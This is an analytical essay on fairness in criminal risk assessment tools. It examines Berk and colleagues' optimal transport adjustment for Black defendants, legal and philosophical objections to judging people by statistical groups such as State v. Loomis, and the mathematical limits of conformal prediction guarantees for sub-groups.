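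The computation ran out of memory at 5,000 people, so Berk and colleagues used 4,000 Black defendants. To avoid repeating it for new defendants, they trained a random forest for each predictor to estimate its transported value from the original 21 values, a step they call smoothing. The tool then outputs a conformal prediction set, calibrated on past White cases, which lists "violent arrest", "no violent arrest" or both.

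### The arraignment study

The test used data on 300,000 people in one large urban jurisdiction whom magistrates had released at arraignment. The researchers forecast whether each person would be arrested for a violent crime within 21 months. They started with about 70 possible predictors and dropped those that local stakeholders might consider unfair, including race, zip code, employment, juvenile records and arrests for minor crimes. They treated a missed violent arrest as eight times as bad as a false forecast of one.

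Before transport, the White-trained model forecast a violent arrest for 28 percent of White defendants and 41 percent of Black defendants. The actual rates were 7.5 and 11 percent. The 8-to-1 weighting made both forecasts far too high. The racial gap must come from the predictors, since the model was the same for everyone.

After transport, the two groups had almost identical distributions of age, prior violent arrests and age at first adult charge. The table shows the share of each group that received each prediction set at 95 percent coverage.

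| Prediction set | White defendants | Black defendants, transported | Black defendants, after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violent arrest | 58% | 58% | 54% |
| Violent arrest | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Both | 39% | 39% | 43% |

Only 3 percent of each group received a set that contained "violent arrest" alone. At this level of coverage, most of the earlier forecasts of violence were too uncertain to rule out "no violent arrest". Smoothing moved 4 percent of Black defendants from "no violent arrest" to "both". Whether this matters depends on what magistrates do with an uncertain forecast. Berk and colleagues suggest that a magistrate could wait for more information.

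If two groups have the same distribution of predictor values, the same model must give them the same distribution of forecasts. The match between the two groups' forecasts therefore shows that the computation worked and that smoothing did little damage to it, but it is not separate evidence that the forecasts are fair.

### Why equal forecasts are the only test

Berk and colleagues distinguish between internal and external fairness. Internal fairness compares groups using the tool's forecasts and the recorded data. External fairness compares the forecasts with what would have happened if the police had treated Black defendants like similarly situated White defendants, which nobody can observe. False positive rates, forecasting error and calibration all require outcomes, and the recorded ones may reflect the unequal policing that the method is meant to correct for. Checking whether both groups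 receive the same mix of forecasts requires no outcomes, so this is the only measure on which Berk and colleagues claim success.

They describe two conditions that would together allow the recorded data to establish more, but consider both unrealistic. First, the map would have to give each Black defendant exactly the record that person would have had if White. Second, no unrecorded factor could connect a person's race or record with how the police treat that person after release.

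A version of one of their examples shows why the first condition is so demanding. One Black man has four prior arrests and another has six. The police treated the first as they would a White man, but they watched the second more closely because a relative is in prison, which added five arrests to his record. Under equal policing, the first man would still have four arrests and the second would have one. But if arrests are the only predictor, transport preserves the order of their arrest counts and gives the second man the longer record. Transport can therefore correct the average for a group without identifying which people the police treated unfairly.

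The argument explains why other measures are unreliable, but it does not show that equal forecasts are enough to justify a procedure. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that a magistrate could also equalise the forecasts by flipping a coin. They reply, rightly, that a real procedure must not be arbitrary, but then their own procedure needs a justification besides equal forecasts. That justification has to be that the transported record is closer than the original to what the person deserves to be judged on.

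### Identical records, different forecasts

Under this method, two 18-year-olds with the same three robbery arrests can receive different forecasts because one is Black and the other is White. This breaks the simplest rule of equal treatment, that people with the same recorded facts should get the same forecast. Berk and colleagues answer that they seek fairness between classes and make no claim about whether any particular person is treated fairly.

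A better reply is that the two records may not mean the same thing. If the Black defendant would have had only one arrest under equal policing, the two defendants are not alike. But the map makes its adjustment without evidence about either person's arrests, so a Black defendant whose record is accurate gets a reduction too. The map also changes age, for example by treating an 18-year-old as 20. Unequal policing may affect the ages of the people who end up in court, but it cannot make an individual defendant two years younger, so this adjustment does not correct for a false or excessive arrest.

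The tool also stops being calibrated to recorded arrests. Suppose a model gives White defendants accurate probabilities that average 7.5 percent. If transport gives Black defendants the same distribution of probabilities, theirs will also average 7.5 percent, although 11 percent of them had a violent arrest. The 95 percent coverage guarantee comes from White cases, so it extends to Black defendants only if their outcomes match those of their White counterparts.

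Berk and Kuchibhotla accept that a fair tool may underestimate risk in an unfair world, and say some people would consider that a good result. This defence is reasonable if policing explains the difference between 7.5 and 11 percent, but Berk and colleagues do not claim that it explains all of it. They note that most victims and perpetrators of recent shootings in many American cities are Black, and they attribute this to easy access to guns and long-term disadvantage, not to overpolicing. To the extent that the difference in violence is real, the transported forecast underestimates the danger, even if its causes are unjust.

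*Affirmative Algorithms* (Zhang 2022) defends lower risk scores for Black defendants with an argument that does not depend on errors in their records. Zhang starts from relational equality, the idea that people should be able to relate to one another as moral equals and take full part in a democracy. In an unjust society, pretrial detention can particularly harm Black communities' access to the basic capabilities people need to do this. Like Long's argument for different thresholds, Zhang's supports an adjustment that matches the extra harm of detention, which optimal transport does not measure.

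### Whether anyone is worse off

Berk and colleagues describe their method as a Pareto improvement for the two classes, meaning one gains and neither loses. White defendants receive the same forecasts they would have received if there were no Black defendants, while Black defendants receive more favourable ones. They compare this to Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, which benefited women as a class even though only a small fraction became college athletes.

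Forecasting Black defendants as if they were White doesn't change the forecasts for White defendants, but it may change the decisions made about them. Berk and Kuchibhotla mention that jail capacity usually limits how many people a court can detain. If magistrates fill a fixed number of places with the people who have the worst forecasts, lowering the forecast risk of Black defendants moves White defendants up the list. White defendants are unaffected only if the court judges each forecast by itself and lets the number of detainees fall.

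The claim also leaves out victims. In the test data, the White-trained model forecast violence for 41 percent of about 101,000 Black defendants. In a further check, Berk and colleagues transported the outcomes as well as the predictors, and the share was 30 percent. At that rate, about 11,000 defendants would no longer be forecast to commit violence. Before transport, 18 percent of the people with a forecast of violence had a violent arrest, compared with 7 percent of the others. If the rate for these 11,000 is between those two figures, roughly 800 to 2,000 of them would have a violent arrest that the tool no longer forecasts, and at least 9,000 would avoid a false forecast.

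Under the study's 8-to-1 weighting, the change does more harm than good if more than about 1,200 of the 11,000 have a violent arrest. That number falls within the range, so the change could do net harm or net good. Magistrates had released everyone in the data, so compared with current practice, even the adjusted tool might have led them to detain some people who became violent.

At the end of their paper, Berk and Elzarka note that the city that supplied their data had 351 homicides in 2018, and that 92 percent of the victims were Black. They ask whether it is fair to discount these deaths. Many of the people harmed by a missed forecast would therefore belong to the class that the method is supposed to help, so a comparison that counts only defendants cannot show that the class as a whole is better off.

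### Race as a legal remedy

The method uses each defendant's race to make forecasts, so courts would subject it to the strict review they apply to racial classifications. Berk and colleagues hope their method could survive this review because it would make protection more equal. They also point out that nobody can sue in federal court without an actual injury, and that White defendants' forecasts stay the same.

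Neither point is very secure. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), California's prison authority argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that its policy of segregating prisoners by race was neutral because it segregated all of them equally. The Court held that racial classifications receive close scrutiny "even when they may be said to burden or benefit the races equally". A county would therefore still have to justify the classification even if it showed that no race loses. A White defendant in jail could also claim an injury by arguing that a Black defendant with the same record would have received a better forecast, and perhaps release.

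The law does not forbid every use of race in designing a tool. The law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that some ways of taking race into account do not discriminate against White people, and so should not have to meet the heavy burden courts place on affirmative action. Her argument fits the choice of training data better than it fits optimal transport, which replaces a Black person's record but leaves a White person's unchanged. The Supreme Court has also become less receptive to racial remedies since Berk and colleagues wrote. In 2023 it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

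A county could reduce the legal risk by training its algorithm only on White cases and then using every defendant's real record, as Yang and Dobbie recommend. People with identical records would then receive identical forecasts. In New York City pretrial data, this method and a related one substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used tools. But with this method alone, the county would keep the disparity in forecasts of violence that Berk and colleagues found after White-only training and set out to remove.

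## The case against judging a person by a statistical group

Identical forecasts, sub-group guarantees, equal error rates and transported records all use other people's past conduct to estimate what someone will do. Some lawyers and philosophers object to this, however well a tool does it. In their view, sharing an age, a neighbourhood and an arrest record with people who reoffended is no reason to treat someone as a reoffender.

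Critics make three independent arguments against judging a person by a statistical group. The first is the moral claim that criminal law must judge people on their own conduct. The second is that the choice of group is arbitrary, because everyone belongs to many groups with different rates of reoffending. The third is that group statistics are too imprecise to apply to one person.

### What criminal law owes the individual

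In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, the law professor Sonja Starr (2014) objects to tools that let sex, poverty or family background affect a sentence. Under a Missouri instrument, for example, an unemployed 20-year-old who dropped out of high school loses six points for those facts alone and cannot rate better than average, even with no criminal history and a fairly minor offence.

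Starr argues that the U.S. Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected judging individuals by group statistics, even when the statistics were sound. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state cited drunk-driving arrest rates of 2 percent for young men and 0.18 percent for young women. The Court struck the law down. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), a state court had jailed a man on probation because he could not pay his fine and restitution, and Georgia argued that his poverty made new crimes more likely. The Supreme Court refused to let the state class him as dangerous by "lumping him together with other poor persons".

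Age is harder to fit into this argument, since courts readily let governments classify people by age. Starr objects to its use on policy grounds. Judges often treat youth as a reason to blame someone less, but in a risk tool it raises the person's score.

She does not object to all generalisation. A legal blood alcohol limit also generalises, because some drivers could drive safely above it. She would also let judges predict risk from past crimes. Her argument therefore concerns which predictors are acceptable. It gives no reason to reject a tool that uses only criminal history, although such a tool still judges people by a group.

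Leaving out a predictor can also be unfair. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women have a certain record, and that 40 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women reoffend. A tool that ignores sex gives them all a 30 percent risk, so the men's reoffending raises the women's scores. Judge Michael Marcus, whom Starr quotes, argues that courts fail to treat like offenders alike if they ignore facts "that make them quite unalike in risk". Starr replies that Oklahoma could have made the same argument for letting women buy beer at a younger age than men, and that under the Court's approach nobody is entitled to a favourable generalisation about their sex. This answers the constitutional argument well, but a woman sent to prison because of the 30 percent figure still has a reasonable complaint.

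In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen (2021) proposes that the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens. On this view, wrongdoing by some people does not justify imposing extra burdens on others who resemble them. Jorgensen argues that it can't be a right to personalised treatment, because a tool with many predictors fits its results to each person more closely than a broad sentencing category does. A right to be presumed law-abiding would not cover sentencing, since a conviction defeats the presumption.

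Jorgensen derives three conditions for using a predictor. People must be able to control it and to find out that officials use it. If it imposes extra burdens that some people cannot avoid, those same people must gain more from its use than they lose. These conditions exclude age, sex, race, neighbourhood, income, education and previous contact with the police. Age was one of the most important predictors in Kuchibhotla and Berk's model. Jorgensen doubts that the remaining predictors would forecast street crime well enough to justify a tool. She sees more promise in white-collar crime, where extra scrutiny falls on people who can better bear it.

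Some practices that involve no algorithm, such as money bail, also violate Jorgensen's principle. Bail is typically $10,000, and the people who stay in jail because they cannot post bond have a median income of about $15,000 a year.

But the principle is difficult to satisfy. A tool that uses sex burdens some men because of what other men did, while a tool that ignores sex burdens some women because of what men did. The only complete solution is to stop imposing burdens based on forecasts. In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera builds on Jorgensen's work and rejects predictive punishment as incompatible with negative retributivism, the view that the state must not punish people more than they deserve. That position is consistent, but it would also stop judges from lengthening sentences based on their own estimates of risk. It offers less guidance about bail, which is not supposed to be a punishment.

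### *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped three other charges on terms that still allowed the judge to consider them.

The presentence report contained COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

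In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered three claims that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure.

Eric Loomis argued first that he could not check the accuracy of his risk scores, because Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could check the report's 21 answers about his criminal history, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. A defendant can therefore correct a mistaken fact but cannot learn how much it affected the scores.

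He also claimed a right to an individual sentence instead of one that relied on group data. The court agreed that a score which decided the sentence would raise due process problems. It noted that someone who has never committed a violent offence can still score medium or high for risk of violence if they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age, and have previously failed on supervision. But it held that considering the score alongside other facts gives a judge more information for reaching an individual sentence.

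Loomis's last claim was that COMPAS took account of his sex. The court found that this made the scores more accurate, and that he had not proved the judge relied on his sex. He had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not have to answer the kind of argument Starr makes.

Loomis lost, but the court limited how judges may use the scores. They can help a judge to divert low-risk offenders from prison, set conditions of supervision and assess whether someone can live safely in the community, although they may not be the deciding factor. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with COMPAS scores must also warn that:

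- the developer has kept secret how the tool weighs facts and calculates scores;
- the scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment;
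- the developer intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply because a judge who decides that an offender cannot live safely in the community has usually decided on prison, so the same score is relevant to both a permitted question and a forbidden one. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Yet considering a score serves no purpose if it can never change the result. The trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, so the court did not have to decide what happens when scores change a sentence. Justice Abrahamson added that the court itself had not understood COMPAS. It had refused a brief from Northpointe, then repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and received few answers.

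### One man, several groups

An expert witness for Loomis, David Thompson, testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. This is an instance of the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates of reoffending, and no fact about the person makes one of them the correct group. The developer of a tool chooses the group by choosing which predictors to use.

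Suppose a tool uses only age, sex and number of prior arrests. Its developer then adds whether a close relative has been in prison, and later whether the person has a steady job.

| Group | Men | New arrest within two years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 26, two prior arrests | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| The same, with a relative who has been in prison | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| The same, with such a relative and a steady job | 60 | 12 | 20% |

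A man with a brother in prison and a steady job starts with an estimated 20 percent chance of arrest. The estimate rises to 45 percent when the developer adds one new predictor and returns to 20 percent when the developer adds a second, though the man has done nothing in the meantime. If the county's threshold is one in three, his forecast changes from no arrest to arrest and back.

All three versions of the tool are calibrated, so calibration cannot show which one to use. A sub-group guarantee cannot show this either, because the choice of predictors defines the sub-groups. The people "similarly situated" to this man, in Kuchibhotla and Berk's sense, change whenever the predictors change.

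In *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, Dancy (2026) writes that a person's risk score can rise because their family or friends have committed crimes, their parents neglected them, or they have experienced domestic violence. Dancy warns that risk assessment tools may treat people as predestined to offend.

A federal court in New York faced a similar problem when it sentenced Charles Shonubi, who had smuggled heroin into the country on eight trips. Officers had weighed only the drugs from the trip on which they caught him, so the prosecution used average seizures from other smugglers at the same airport to estimate the total. Jorgensen recounts that Judge Newman sent the case back on appeal because the figures related to drug trafficking in general "and not to Shonubi specifically".

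Forecasts can still be useful despite the reference class problem. The original 20 percent was correct given the tool's predictors, and adding the relative's imprisonment improves the forecasts as a whole. With only the original predictors, the tool forecasts no arrest for all 1,000 men and misses 200 arrests. With the new one, it forecasts an arrest for 200 men, is wrong about 110 of them, and misses 110 arrests among the other 800. If a missed arrest is twice as bad as a false alarm, as a threshold of one in three implies, the total loss falls from 400 to 330.

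A narrower group therefore gives more accurate predictions when there is enough data. That doesn't mean a developer should use every predictor that helps, since a county might reasonably decide that a man should not lose his freedom because of his brother. That decision needs a moral argument of the kind Starr and Jorgensen provide. The reference class problem is instead a reason not to speak of "his risk" as though it were a fixed fact about him, like his height.

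Jorgensen argues for a stricter standard, that officials need a resilient belief before they seriously harm someone. A belief is resilient if little if any new information would bring their confidence below the required level. The 45 percent forecast is not resilient, because learning that the man has a job reduces it to 20 percent. But few predictions about human behaviour would pass this test, whether they come from a tool or a judge.

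### Error margins for one person

Suppose a report puts a defendant's risk at 30 percent, with a margin of error from 25 to 35 percent. Starr warns that a judge could mistake this for a precise prediction about the defendant, when it is a precise estimate of a group's average. She illustrates the difference with simulated heights for 400 men and women. The 95 percent confidence interval for women's average height runs from 64.5 to 65.3 inches, but a range with a 95 percent chance of including the next woman's height runs from 59.5 to 70.3 inches.

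In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke tried to calculate a margin of this second kind for two common violence prediction tools. Starr describes their method, which adapts Wilson's standard formula for the 95 percent margin around a percentage:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of people who reoffended, *n* is the number of people observed, and *z* is 1.96. If 45 percent of 400 people reoffended, the margin runs from 40 to 50 percent. Hart and his colleagues set *n* to 1 to represent a single person, which widens the margin to between 4 and 93 percent. Their margins for the two tools were 79 to 89 percentage points wide, and they concluded that the tools could not make accurate predictions about individuals.

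Statisticians replied that this argument confuses uncertainty about a rate with uncertainty about a person. The formula shows how far a group's observed rate might be from its true rate, and *n* is the number of people whose outcomes the researchers know. Setting *n* to 1 describes a study of one person, which could find a rate of 0 or 100 percent but never 45 percent. For a single toss of a fair coin, the adapted formula gives a range of about 5 to 95 percent, although the chance of heads is exactly 50 percent. That 50 percent already reflects the uncertainty about how the coin will land.

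The reply is right. Hart and his colleagues could answer that a single person has only an outcome, not a rate, but then they would have no rate to calculate a margin around. Starr agrees with the critics that a range for one person's outcome should nearly always run from 0 to 1, and a judge learns nothing new from that. An official can still act sensibly on a rate. If the threshold is one in three, for example, any true rate between 40 and 50 percent leads to the same forecast.

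It is more useful to judge tools by how well they separate those who reoffend from those who don't. One measure of this, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a random person who reoffended had a higher score than a random person who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Starr reports that the best tools for predicting reoffending scored about 0.75, and many closer to 0.65. In her height data, sex alone predicts who is taller than average with a score of 0.825. The risk tools do better than chance and may be accurate enough to decide how often someone reports to a probation officer. They are a weaker basis for sending someone to prison, especially when some of their accuracy comes from traits such as sex.

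### Judges generalise too

Defenders of risk tools answer that judges also generalise from groups, but without saying so. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin observed that decisions about treatment and the length of supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition. A judge who expects a young, unemployed man to reoffend is comparing him with defendants he or she remembers, and nobody can inspect that group or calculate its reoffending rate. The warning that scores cannot identify a particular high-risk individual applies equally to the judge's expectation.

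Starr calls the argument that judges already predict risk the "So what else is new?" defence. She accepts that they do, and she cites considerable research suggesting that they sentence women more leniently than men, although modern judges almost never say they consider sex. But she replies that a numerical score leads judges to give risk more weight relative to blame. She tested this in a small experiment with two fictional defendants who had committed slightly different versions of the same crime. Participants who saw only the facts gave the longer sentence to the defendant who seemed more blameworthy. Those who also saw risk scores gave the longer sentence to the other defendant, whose score was higher. Starr calls the results tentative and notes that judges in real cases might behave differently.

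She also argued in 2014 that there was no persuasive evidence that tools predict reoffending better than judges. This argument is weaker now, because the New York bail study found that a model could predict missed court dates much better than judges.

A risk assessment tool may add to a judge's generalisations instead of replacing them. Jorgensen considers a rule under which a high score is enough to justify a harsh decision, but a judge may also make a harsh decision without a high score. Under this rule, defendants would be exposed to the tool's mistakes as well as the judge's.

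Judges also generalise about defendants, as defenders of risk assessment rightly point out, so they do not offer the purely individual judgement that critics want. But this does not make either kind of generalisation fair. If poverty should not lengthen a sentence, it should not do so through a score or a judge's unstated hunch, though a score at least leaves a record that a defendant can challenge.

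### Support instead of restraint

One compromise would be to use scores only in people's favour, for example to release low-risk defendants without bail. Starr objects that this benefits people who already have jobs and education, while others can never qualify. Jorgensen adds that a partial reform may be worse than none, because the majority can ignore an injustice that affects only marginalised people. Jorgensen's argument is a guess about politics, and it would be hard to justify to someone who stays in jail because of it.

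In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the law professor Sandra Mayson argues that the problem lies in prediction itself. All prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past, so if arrests were more common among Black people in the past, an accurate forecast will show the same pattern. She compares prediction to a mirror. In her view, removing predictors that correlate with race, or adjusting the results to make them equal, distorts the reflection, and returning to judges' intuition makes it less clear.

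Mayson would first have officials decide which risks matter. If the concern is serious crime, and no data fairly represent how often different groups commit it, officials have no basis for predicting it. They should not predict "any arrest" instead just because arrests are easier to measure. Where the data are good enough, she would respond to high risk with support instead of restraint whenever possible.

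If a risk assessment tool were used to offer help, a person it wrongly rated as high risk would receive unnecessary help instead of unnecessary detention, much as in Long's example of a government that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. This use is also closer to the purpose that Loomis's presentence report gave for COMPAS, which was to identify people who could benefit from treatment and other programmes.

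One difficulty is that support can become restraint if a court orders someone to attend a programme and jails them for missing it. Another is that a risk score does not show who would benefit from support. Starr points out that judges need to know how a sentence would change a person's risk, which current tools do not try to estimate. The same is true of support. Measuring these effects takes experiments such as the Philadelphia trial of lighter supervision.

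In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green (2020) doubts that better tools will lead to reform. Green judges reforms by whether they reduce the role of prisons, and argues that risk tools leave officials free to decide otherwise. Someone still has to set the thresholds, and some tools give their highest risk label to groups with rearrest rates as low as 3.8 percent. After police in New Jersey rearrested several defendants whom courts had released while they faced gun charges, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to change the tool so that it would recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk.

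Green also criticises the choice to measure only the risk of crime. People released by a court have more opportunity to offend in the near future than people in jail, so release always looks worse by that measure. The measure leaves out the harms of detention, which include making people more likely to plead guilty and, in the long run, to commit further crimes.

Green thinks a tool that passes a fairness test could even slow reform by making an unjust system look neutral. Green also takes the conflict between calibration and equal error rates as proof that applying the same rule to everyone cannot produce real equality in an unequal society. The theorem does not prove that much, since it concerns the properties of risk scores and holds whatever caused the difference in base rates. But the New Jersey case supports Green's more practical point. A city could use a model like the one in the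 New York bail study to detain either fewer people or more.

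## Whether a guarantee can hold for every sub-group

A narrower group gives a more accurate forecast only if the developer has records on enough of its members. The sub-group guarantee has to hold for every combination of predictor values, so it requires the narrowest groups possible. Kuchibhotla and Berk accept that no method can provide this guarantee in general from a limited number of cases. The reason helps explain which weaker guarantees a department can have.

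### The impossibility theorem

Vladimir Vovk proved the result in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) restated and extended it in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. The theorem is about methods that learn from a limited number of past cases and make no assumptions about how outcomes depend on predictors, not even that similar people behave similarly. It also requires that exact predictor values practically never recur, as when one predictor is a very precise measurement. If such a method meets the sub-group guarantee, then

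P(*y* ∈ *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − α for every *x* and every *y*

The prediction set for any person has to include each possible outcome, however unlikely, with a probability of at least 1 − α. With three outcomes and 70 percent coverage, the sets must list at least 3 × 0.7, or 2.1, outcomes on average. A department could achieve the same coverage and average set size without any data by listing all three outcomes for a random 70 percent of people and none for the rest. In the probation study, the sets listed about one and a quarter outcomes per person, but they aimed for 70 percent coverage only on average across people.

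Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the theorem by imagining a failure too rare for the data to reveal. Pick any predictor values *x* and any outcome *y*, such as a violent arrest for someone whose record looks harmless. Then imagine a second population that differs from the real one in a single way: one person in a billion has exactly the values *x*, and all of these people go on to have the outcome *y*. The guarantee has to hold in that population too, so the set for *x* must include *y* with a probability of at least 1 − α. But among 102,555 past cases, the number in the probation data, the chance of finding even one of these people is about 1 in 10,000. The method almost always sees the same data as it would in the real population, so it has to produce the same sets there. With *n* past cases and a share ε of these rare people, the probability that the real set for *x* includes *y* is at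 least

1 − α − *n*ε

Since ε can be as small as we like, the last term disappears.

Zhang and Candès (2026) explain the same problem in *Posterior Conformal Prediction*, using election forecasts for US counties. If a county's features together identify it as Santa Clara, no other county shares them all, so votes elsewhere cannot help predict its result unless the forecaster assumes that similar counties vote in similar ways.

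The theorem also rules out a method that gives short lists when similar people behave similarly and long ones only when they do not, because a method that is valid for every population must be uninformative in all those where exact values never recur. A developer who wants useful lists therefore has to make an assumption, usually that risk changes gradually with age and criminal record. That is often reasonable, but the guarantee then holds only to the extent that the assumption does.

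Similar limits apply to risk scores. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites impossibility proofs for estimates of the average outcome among people with given predictor values. When the outcome is arrest or no arrest, that average is the risk of arrest.

### When predictors take few values

Criminal records consist mostly of whole numbers, such as ages and counts of arrests, so the same combination of values can recur and the theorem does not strictly apply. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a developer can then calibrate separately for each combination, and the guarantee will hold for all of them. If a combination does not appear in the past cases, the method lists every possible outcome.

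This works well with a few predictors, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If Kuchibhotla and Berk had reduced each of their 17 predictors to two values, such as under 30 or not, there would have been 131,072 (2¹⁷) possible cells, more than the 102,555 people in their data. Only half of those people were available for calibration, an average of 0.4 per cell. A cell needs at least three past cases before the method can rule out any outcome at 70 percent coverage, and at least nine at 90 percent.

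Checking the guarantee takes far more data. If a cell's true coverage is 90 percent, a check on *n* people has a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ *n*)

The margin is 3 percentage points when *n* is about 384. Checking every cell this closely would take about 50 million people. The 51,277 calibration cases would cover about 133 cells, roughly the number that seven yes-or-no predictors produce.

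Some cells would be crowded and many empty, since few probationers have, for example, a prior arrest for murder. A department could probably give a useful guarantee to people with common records, but people with unusual records would get a list of all three outcomes. Such a list reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help an official decide.

### Why a minimum group size is not enough

One compromise is to require, say, 95 percent coverage only in groups that make up at least a tenth of the caseload. A developer can achieve this crudely by aiming for 99.5 percent coverage overall. The sets then fail for 0.5 percent of people, and even if those people all belonged to one group of the minimum size, they would be only 5 percent of it. Barber and colleagues proved that, when exact values never recur, no method can do essentially better than this. For 70 percent coverage in every such group, the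 developer would have to aim for 97 percent overall.

A guarantee for every group is difficult because some groups are absurd. If no two people share exact predictor values, a list of those values can pick out any set of people, including those whose conduct the model rated least likely. To cover that group, the tool has to list unlikely outcomes for everybody. But nobody would call these people similarly situated, since all they have in common is that the model predicted their conduct badly.

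Barber and colleagues therefore limit which groups count. They measure the variety of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of people whom the groups can divide in every possible way. With 17 predictors, the collection of all groups of the form "everyone who scores above some threshold on some points scale" has a VC dimension of 18. For numerical outcomes, they show that a method can give nearly ideal prediction ranges if the VC dimension is much smaller than δ*n*/log²*n*, where δ is the smallest share of the caseload that counts as a group and *n* is the number of calibration cases. With 51,277 cases and a δ of one tenth, that limit is about 44. Comparing 18 with 44 is rough because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, but it suggests that the probation data are barely large enough, if at all, for even this fairly simple collection.

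### Guarantees for named groups

The most direct solution is to name a few groups in advance and calibrate separately for each. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) applied this to protected groups in *With Malice Towards None* and called the aim equalised coverage. If a group has *m* calibration cases and no two scores are tied, its coverage is at least the target and at most 1/(*m* + 1) above it.

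The method was tested on survey data about 15,656 Americans' use of medical services, with the aim that the predicted ranges would contain the true figure for 90 percent of people. With one cut-off for everyone, they did so for 92 percent of non-White people and 87 percent of White people. With a separate cut-off for each group, they did so for 90 percent of both. The ranges had been the same length for everyone, but they were now 15 percent longer for White people, whose use of services was harder to predict.

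Romano and colleagues think it is better to reveal such a difference than to hide it, since it may prompt someone to collect better data. That seems right for a researcher or a legislature, but it is less comforting to a probationer who is under close supervision because their longer list includes "violent arrest". Equalised coverage also requires the developer to record and use the protected trait, which for race raises the same legal problem as transported records.

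The guarantee holds only if the developer chooses the groups without looking at the calibration outcomes. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand whether, for example, to treat men under 30 as one group or to give those with jobs a separate guarantee.

Equal coverage for two races can also hide differences between people who behave alike. Using income data, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* that equalised coverage still left low-income women with less coverage than men on the same income. They propose equal coverage among people with the same outcome. This is close to equal error rates, and it conflicts with equalised coverage for a similar reason. Suppose a tool's sets contain the true outcome for 80 percent of people with no new arrest and 50 percent of people with one, whatever their race. At the base rates in ProPublica's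 Broward data, overall coverage would be about 65 percent for Black defendants and 68 percent for White defendants. Wang and colleagues present it as a theorem that the two goals always conflict when outcomes differ between groups and coverage differs between outcomes. That is correct for two outcomes, but with three or more, both can occasionally hold by coincidence.

### Two overlapping groups

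Separate calibration assumes that each person belongs to one group. A 26-year-old man with five prior arrests belongs to two, people under 30 and people with long records, and these groups may need different cut-offs. In this invented example, the target is 70 percent, and a lower cut-off means longer prediction sets. The last three columns give the number of people whose set contains the true outcome.

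| | People | Cut-off 0.6 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, long record | 100 | 40 | 55 | 65 |
| Under 30, short record | 200 | 140 | 155 | 170 |
| 30 or over, long record | 200 | 130 | 140 | 145 |
| 30 or over, short record | 500 | 420 | 435 | 450 |

With a cut-off of 0.6 for everyone, coverage is 73 percent overall but only 60 percent for people under 30 and 57 percent for people with long records. Reaching 70 percent in each group requires a cut-off of 0.5 for people under 30 and 0.4 for people with long records.

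Barber and colleagues give each person the most cautious cut-off of any group they belong to, so people under 30 with long records get 0.4. Coverage is then 70 percent for people with long records and 73 percent for people under 30. The extra 3 points come from lists that are longer than the guarantee requires. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes the method as computationally intensive and too conservative.

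*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) avoids the excess by setting the cut-offs jointly, so that every named group has exactly the target coverage. But neither method guarantees anything for people who belong to both groups. In the example, the cautious rule covers 65 percent of them, which is possible because people over 30 with long records raise the average for the long-record group. If the county wants a guarantee for young men with long records, it has to name them as a third group.

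Gibbs and colleagues' method also covers changes in the caseload, which they express as weights. van der Laan and Alaa (2024), in *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, write this kind of condition as

E[*h*(*X*) × ((1 − α) − *V*)] = 0

where *V* is 1 if the set contains the true outcome and 0 if it does not. If the weight *h*(*X*) is 1 for people under 30 and 0 for everyone else, the condition gives the under-30s exactly the target coverage. If *h* rises with the number of prior arrests, it does the same for a caseload that has shifted towards longer records. The developer chooses a collection of weights, and the condition has to hold for all of them.

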